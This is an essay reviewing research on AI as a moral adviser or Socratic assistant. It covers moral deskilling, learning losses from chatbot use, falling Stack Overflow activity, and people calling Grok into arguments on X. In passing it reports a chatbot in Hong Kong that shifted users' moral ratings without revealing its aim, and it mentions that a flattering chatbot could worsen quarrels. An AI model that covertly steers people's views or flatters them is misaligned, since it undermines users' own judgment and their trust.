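Mill thought Socrates's questioning had once supplied the kind of opposition that settled beliefs lack. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose an AI that would do something similar. They reject what they call exhaustive enhancement, in which a machine decides and people obey. They also reject a milder version, in which a user chooses her values and the machine works out what follows from them. If that machine broke down, they say, she might decide little better than before she had it.

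With their assistant, the user answers first and makes the final judgment. In between, it checks her facts, asks what she means by her terms and points out gaps in her logic. It also warns her when a view departs sharply from common sense, and when she may be too tired or hungry to think well. If Paul started with "My money covers my share," the assistant could ask what it is a share of, and whether he has counted the hours between midnight and six.

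An early program about a real patient, Dax Cowart, worked partly this way. Cowart had severe burns and wanted his doctors to stop treating him. The program asked users whether the doctors should let him die, showed them interviews with him, his mother and the medical staff, and then asked again.

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI can do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it strengthens their capacity to decide for themselves. In Revel's experiment, the closest test of this claim, a chatbot that asked neutral questions improved the discussions people then had with each other. But questions can also steer people, as when the chatbot in Hong Kong shifted moral ratings without revealing its aim.

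A Socratic assistant is also the wrong tool in some situations. When a doctor is waiting in the middle of the night, Helen doesn't need to be asked what she means by "wish". And if the assistant has already reached the right verdict, that Paul should be doing some of the nights, Helen keeps doing them all during the weeks it spends helping him discover this. His moral education may be worth having, but she shouldn't have to do extra nights for it. The AI could give him the verdict first and question him about it afterwards, though he would still be answering the AI, and not his sister, until he called her.

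### Which losses depend on the AI being wrong?

Some objections to AI adjudicators fail if the AI makes no mistakes. Lara and Deckers say that obeying a machine would stop moral progress by locking in today's values, as a nineteenth-century machine might have locked in that era's views on slavery. But if the machine's verdicts had been correct, they would have been against slavery from the start. Bias against men, or in favour of existing policies, is likewise a fault of particular systems, not of adjudication itself.

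The same is true of losing a second opinion. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should treat an AI's output as one reason to weigh with their other evidence, rather than as a replacement for their own judgment. Suppose again that Paul is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 95 per cent, that their mistakes are independent, and that the question has a yes-or-no answer. They are then right about 98 per cent of the time when they agree (0.665 ÷ 0.68), and the AI is right about 89 per cent of the time when they disagree (0.285 ÷ 0.32). Paul should usually follow the AI either way, but he can tell how sure to be by comparing its answer with his own. If the AI were never wrong, his judgment would add nothing to the accuracy of the answer.

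The other losses can happen even when the verdict is correct. Paul can follow it without understanding the reasons for it or noticing the next problem, and Helen can have her nights free again without hearing him acknowledge what he left her to do. Both losses happen if the siblings treat the verdict as the end of the matter, and they can avoid much of the harm by talking about it afterwards.

In practice, people also have to find out whether the AI's verdicts are right. Mill held that people can trust an opinion only if it stays open to challenge. Sliwa points out that nobody can check a mathematician's reliability without relying on somebody's mathematical reasoning, and that this is no reason to distrust mathematicians. But it does mean that somebody has to keep doing mathematics. If everyone took their moral answers from an AI and stopped arguing about them, they would struggle to notice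 its mistakes.

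## Do people argue less, or less well, after relying on AI?

Nobody appears to have tested whether people argue worse about moral questions after months of relying on AI. The closest evidence is that students and programmers who let a chatbot do their work tended to learn less, and that programmers now post fewer questions on public websites for other people to answer.

Relying on AI could weaken moral argument in two ways. People who spend years asking a chatbot who is right could lose the ability to answer objections. Or they could keep that skill but use it less, because they ask the chatbot to settle disputes they would once have argued out with each other. Evidence of one loss isn't evidence of the other, since someone like a retired barrister argues less than she used to but may still argue well.

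### Moral deskilling

Brian Patrick Green, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. He credits the idea to a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Vallor borrowed it from a debate about factories, where automation had made machinists' practical knowledge less valuable but had also created new skilled jobs. She argued that technology could affect moral skills similarly, using examples from automated weapons, new media and social robots. If a robot looked after the siblings' mother at night, for instance, Helen could sleep, but none of the siblings would learn patience by caring for their mother.

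Vallor thought moral skills were necessary for practical wisdom, which is good judgment about what to do in a particular situation. She didn't think people would inevitably lose these skills, since technology could also help them develop such skills, but she doubted that markets and culture were pushing technology in that direction.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that ethical deskilling is more likely to come from changes in what institutions can do than from changes in people's characters. If a town council replaced its public hearings with an AI mediator, every councillor might still argue well, but the council would no longer have a procedure for hearing objections. Testing individual councillors wouldn't detect that loss.

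### Delayed tests of moral judgment

Most of the literature on moral deskilling is conceptual, according to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026). The review mentions a classroom study by Ivanov that found a modest link between AI and students' development, which is consistent with AI displacing human interaction and reflection. The study was a quasi-experiment, so other differences between the students could explain the link.

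Lyu and colleagues and Teng and colleagues both found that people's moral judgments were still shifted two weeks after they talked to a chatbot. But participants only judged the acts, so the tests didn't measure how good their reasons were, or whether they had any.

Teng and colleagues also found that people rated the chatbot that steered them as no more convincing than the one that made small talk. People may therefore be poor judges of how AI has affected their moral thinking, so a survey asking whether they reason worse than before wouldn't be much help.

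### Doing worse once the AI is gone

Researchers have tested unaided performance more directly in mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning, and others without AI. The sessions covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum in each of three grades.

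An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students did 48 per cent better in practice with GPT Base and 127 per cent better with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, so it depended on how the chatbot helped.

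In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks that required learning an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Half of them could use an AI assistant that was able to write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27 (roughly 0.7 standard deviations), and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

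The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. But some people learned well with the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted its users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
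| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their work | 4 | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. But the top group and the people who scored 39 per cent all got their code from the AI, and the main difference was that the top group asked about it afterwards. After a verdict, Paul could likewise ask the chatbot why he was wrong and what Helen might say next.

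The evidence on writing is thinner. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wu and others in which AI improved people's work on tasks such as writing a performance review or a welcome email, but the improvement disappeared when they next worked alone. People gained no lasting skill from using the AI, but that doesn't mean it made them worse than they were before.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment, run with researchers at Bocconi University, involving more than 1,000 students. Access to ChatGPT made the students' work better and more coherent, and a separate exercise in causal reasoning helped in other ways. The students had ChatGPT's help when they produced the better work, so the reported gains don't show how well they would write without it.

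Shen and Tamkin cite a survey by Gerlich in which people who used AI more tended to think less critically. AI use may have caused this, or people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. A researcher behind a June 2026 paper on maths word problems told FutureEd they were worried that "cognitive surrender" might also be happening in writing and science, but did not present this as a finding.

### Would moral argument suffer in the same way?

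These results apply to moral argument only if, as with schoolwork, people need practice to do it well and use AI in a way that skips the practice. The need for practice is plausible, since students who argue for a long time go on to write more balanced essays. As for how people use AI, those who ask chatbots for moral judgments usually leave the judging to the chatbot, which looks more like having it write all the code than like asking it about concepts.

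For reliance on AI to make people argue less well, it must also replace practice that would otherwise have happened. A maths student without a chatbot still has to do the exercises the teacher set, but nobody requires Helen to argue with her brother. Without AI she might spend the evening going over her grievances, and unlike a programmer whose code fails, she would get no sign of where her reasoning had gone wrong.

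Both the maths and the programming experiments tested people who were learning something new, so they don't show that people lose skills they already have. Helen, Paul and Nora have argued since they were children, and an adult who consults a chatbot about some quarrels still gets practice in others, at work or over the washing-up. The results are more worrying for a twelve-year-old who asks an AI about every falling-out with a friend and never learns to deal with one herself.

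### Fewer questions in public

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, is the clearest case of people asking an AI instead. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) reports that weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Activity fell by 15.6 per cent relative to four other platforms that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a later estimate of 25 per cent for the same six months.

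The decline was uneven. Newer users with few social ties on the site left, while experienced contributors stayed. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) compares questions from the two years before ChatGPT's release with those from the three years after. Almost all of the decline in easy questions was on topics that people had already discussed a lot on the site, where an AI had plenty to learn from. The number of difficult questions rose.

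If moral questions followed the same pattern, people would take familiar ones, such as whether to keep an inconvenient promise, to a chatbot and save the hard ones for each other. This could leave more time for the arguments that matter most. But beginners practise on easy questions, and someone who has never argued about a broken promise may be badly prepared for an argument about a dying parent. People with the weakest ties to a group might also be the first to stop arguing with it. Nora, who visits only at Christmas, has less reason than Helen to raise a grievance with the family if she can take it to a chatbot.

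Questions on Stack Overflow usually have an answer that works, though, and the people asking are rarely in a dispute with those who reply. When they ask ChatGPT instead, they mostly forgo help from strangers, not an argument with an opponent. The Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly would be a closer comparison, because commenters there argue about right and wrong.

### Calling Grok into a quarrel

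On the social network X, people can bring an AI into an argument by tagging Grok, a chatbot made by X's sister company xAI. Grok replies publicly in the thread. According to Indicator, the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the site was some version of "is this true".

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 requests to Grok from the spring of 2025. About 80 per cent were replies in existing threads. Only 12.5 per cent were classed as debate, a category that included questions such as "Who is right?" and whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer. Most people used Grok once. Debate made up 18.6 per cent of requests from those who came back, compared with 10.3 per cent from one-time users.

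In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads and concluded that people often treat Grok as an authority in political disputes. In one thread, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates to choose based on competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge".

But people ask Grok to check facts more often than to settle moral disputes. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 47,899 requests from early 2026 and found that nearly 90 per cent of those Grok answered concerned whether a claim was true. The sample came from searches for phrases such as "is this true", so it would miss most moral questions. Only 15.5 per cent of the posts people asked about were themselves replies, so most people were questioning the post that started a thread rather than something another commenter had said to them. About a quarter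 of the requests were rhetorical or contained no real question, and some people tag Grok just to mock whoever wrote the post.

### What happens after the verdict?

After Grok gives a verdict, people in the thread could stop arguing, continue, or start arguing with Grok. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's posts drew 37.5 per cent fewer replies than people's posts in the same thread, which they take as a sign that Grok discourages discussion.

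That conclusion is too strong. People may ignore Grok's verdict and keep arguing with each other, or the argument may already have been over, since people typically called on Grok about five hours after a thread began. Counting replies to Grok can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Some people argue with Grok. One user asked about the side effects of a vaccine preservative, read an answer that drew on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and then asked whether that agency was reliable. Another asked why X had restricted opposition accounts in Turkey and kept challenging the explanation. These users practised part of group argument by stating objections and getting answers, but they did it with a machine instead of the people who disagreed with them.

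An argument can also shift to which AI to believe. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed more than 1.5 million fact-checking requests on X. People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity, a rival AI, were more likely to be Democrats. Of the posts that both AIs had rated, 13.6 per cent were rated true by one and false by the other.

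*@Grok Is This True?* reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which verdicts from AI helped people tell true claims from false ones about as much as professional fact-checks do. But when people knew that a verdict came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently. Verdicts from Perplexity didn't divide them this way. If Paul trusts one chatbot and Helen another, they may end up arguing about the chatbots instead of the nights.

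Researchers could test whether verdicts end arguments by comparing similar threads where someone calls on Grok, some in which it replies and some in which it doesn't. Wack and Warren mention that X now sometimes limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high. Requests from non-subscribers just before and just after such a limit begins would make a reasonable comparison.

### Arguments that would not have happened

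AI may also prompt people to argue more. Groups mentioned more considerations when a bot posted ones they had missed, and people had better discussions after a chatbot prepared them. People who would otherwise have kept quiet may speak up if an AI makes it safer. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people made themselves with 50 made by calling on Grok. Within a day, 72 per cent of the people's own corrections had attracted at least one personal attack, but none of those made through Grok had.

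Someone who fears abuse might therefore use Grok to challenge a false claim when she would otherwise have said nothing. But people may have chosen Grok for milder disputes. Most of Grok's replies also get no response, so they may attract fewer insults partly because nobody answers them.

How an AI behaves in a discussion may affect whether people reply to each other less. *AI-human hybrid conversations* reports an experiment in which 221 students took part in nine online discussions. In the discussions without AI, each student replied to other students 0.48 times on average. With an AI that mostly asked questions, this fell to 0.35, and students replied to the AI 0.32 times. With an AI that had a persona and told personal stories, students replied to each other 0.50 times and to the AI 0.27 times.

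The first AI seems to have replaced some human conversation while increasing the total amount of conversation, and the second seems to have increased human conversation. There were only three discussions of each kind, so these differences could be due to chance. The students were also swapping stories about things like Thanksgiving, and had little to disagree about.

In private quarrels, consulting an AI may mainly replace brooding. Even a mediocre chatbot could be better than brooding if it mentioned the other person's side, though a flattering one could be worse.

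### Finding out what AI replaces

To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to know what people would have done without the AI. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a quarrel. Without the chatbot, 40 would have talked to the other person and 60 would have said nothing. If the chatbot leads 10 of the 40 to skip the conversation but encourages 15 of the 60 to start one, the number of conversations rises to 45. If it leads 20 to skip it and encourages only 5, the number falls to 25. Researchers who followed only chatbot users would count 45 or 25 conversations but couldn't tell whether the chatbot had raised or lowered the number.

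Researchers could recruit people in a real dispute and randomly assign them to an AI that gives verdicts, an AI that questions them and argues the other side, or no AI. Participants would record each week whether they had talked to the other person about the dispute. Comparing the groups would show whether using AI gave people fewer or more occasions to argue.

To measure skill, researchers would have everyone argue without AI about a new moral question with someone who really disagrees, once at the start and again several months later. Judges who didn't know which group anyone was in would score how well participants answered objections and whether they changed their position when they had reason to. The final session could be a surprise so that nobody could rehearse for it. Barcaui likewise gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without ChatGPT.

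Keeping the third group away from AI would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35 and 25 per cent of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, despite stricter warnings in the second. The share would probably be higher over several months of a family quarrel. Researchers might do better to let everyone keep their chatbots and randomly vary how the chatbots respond, for example so that some users see the question "Have you told your brother this?" before they get a verdict.
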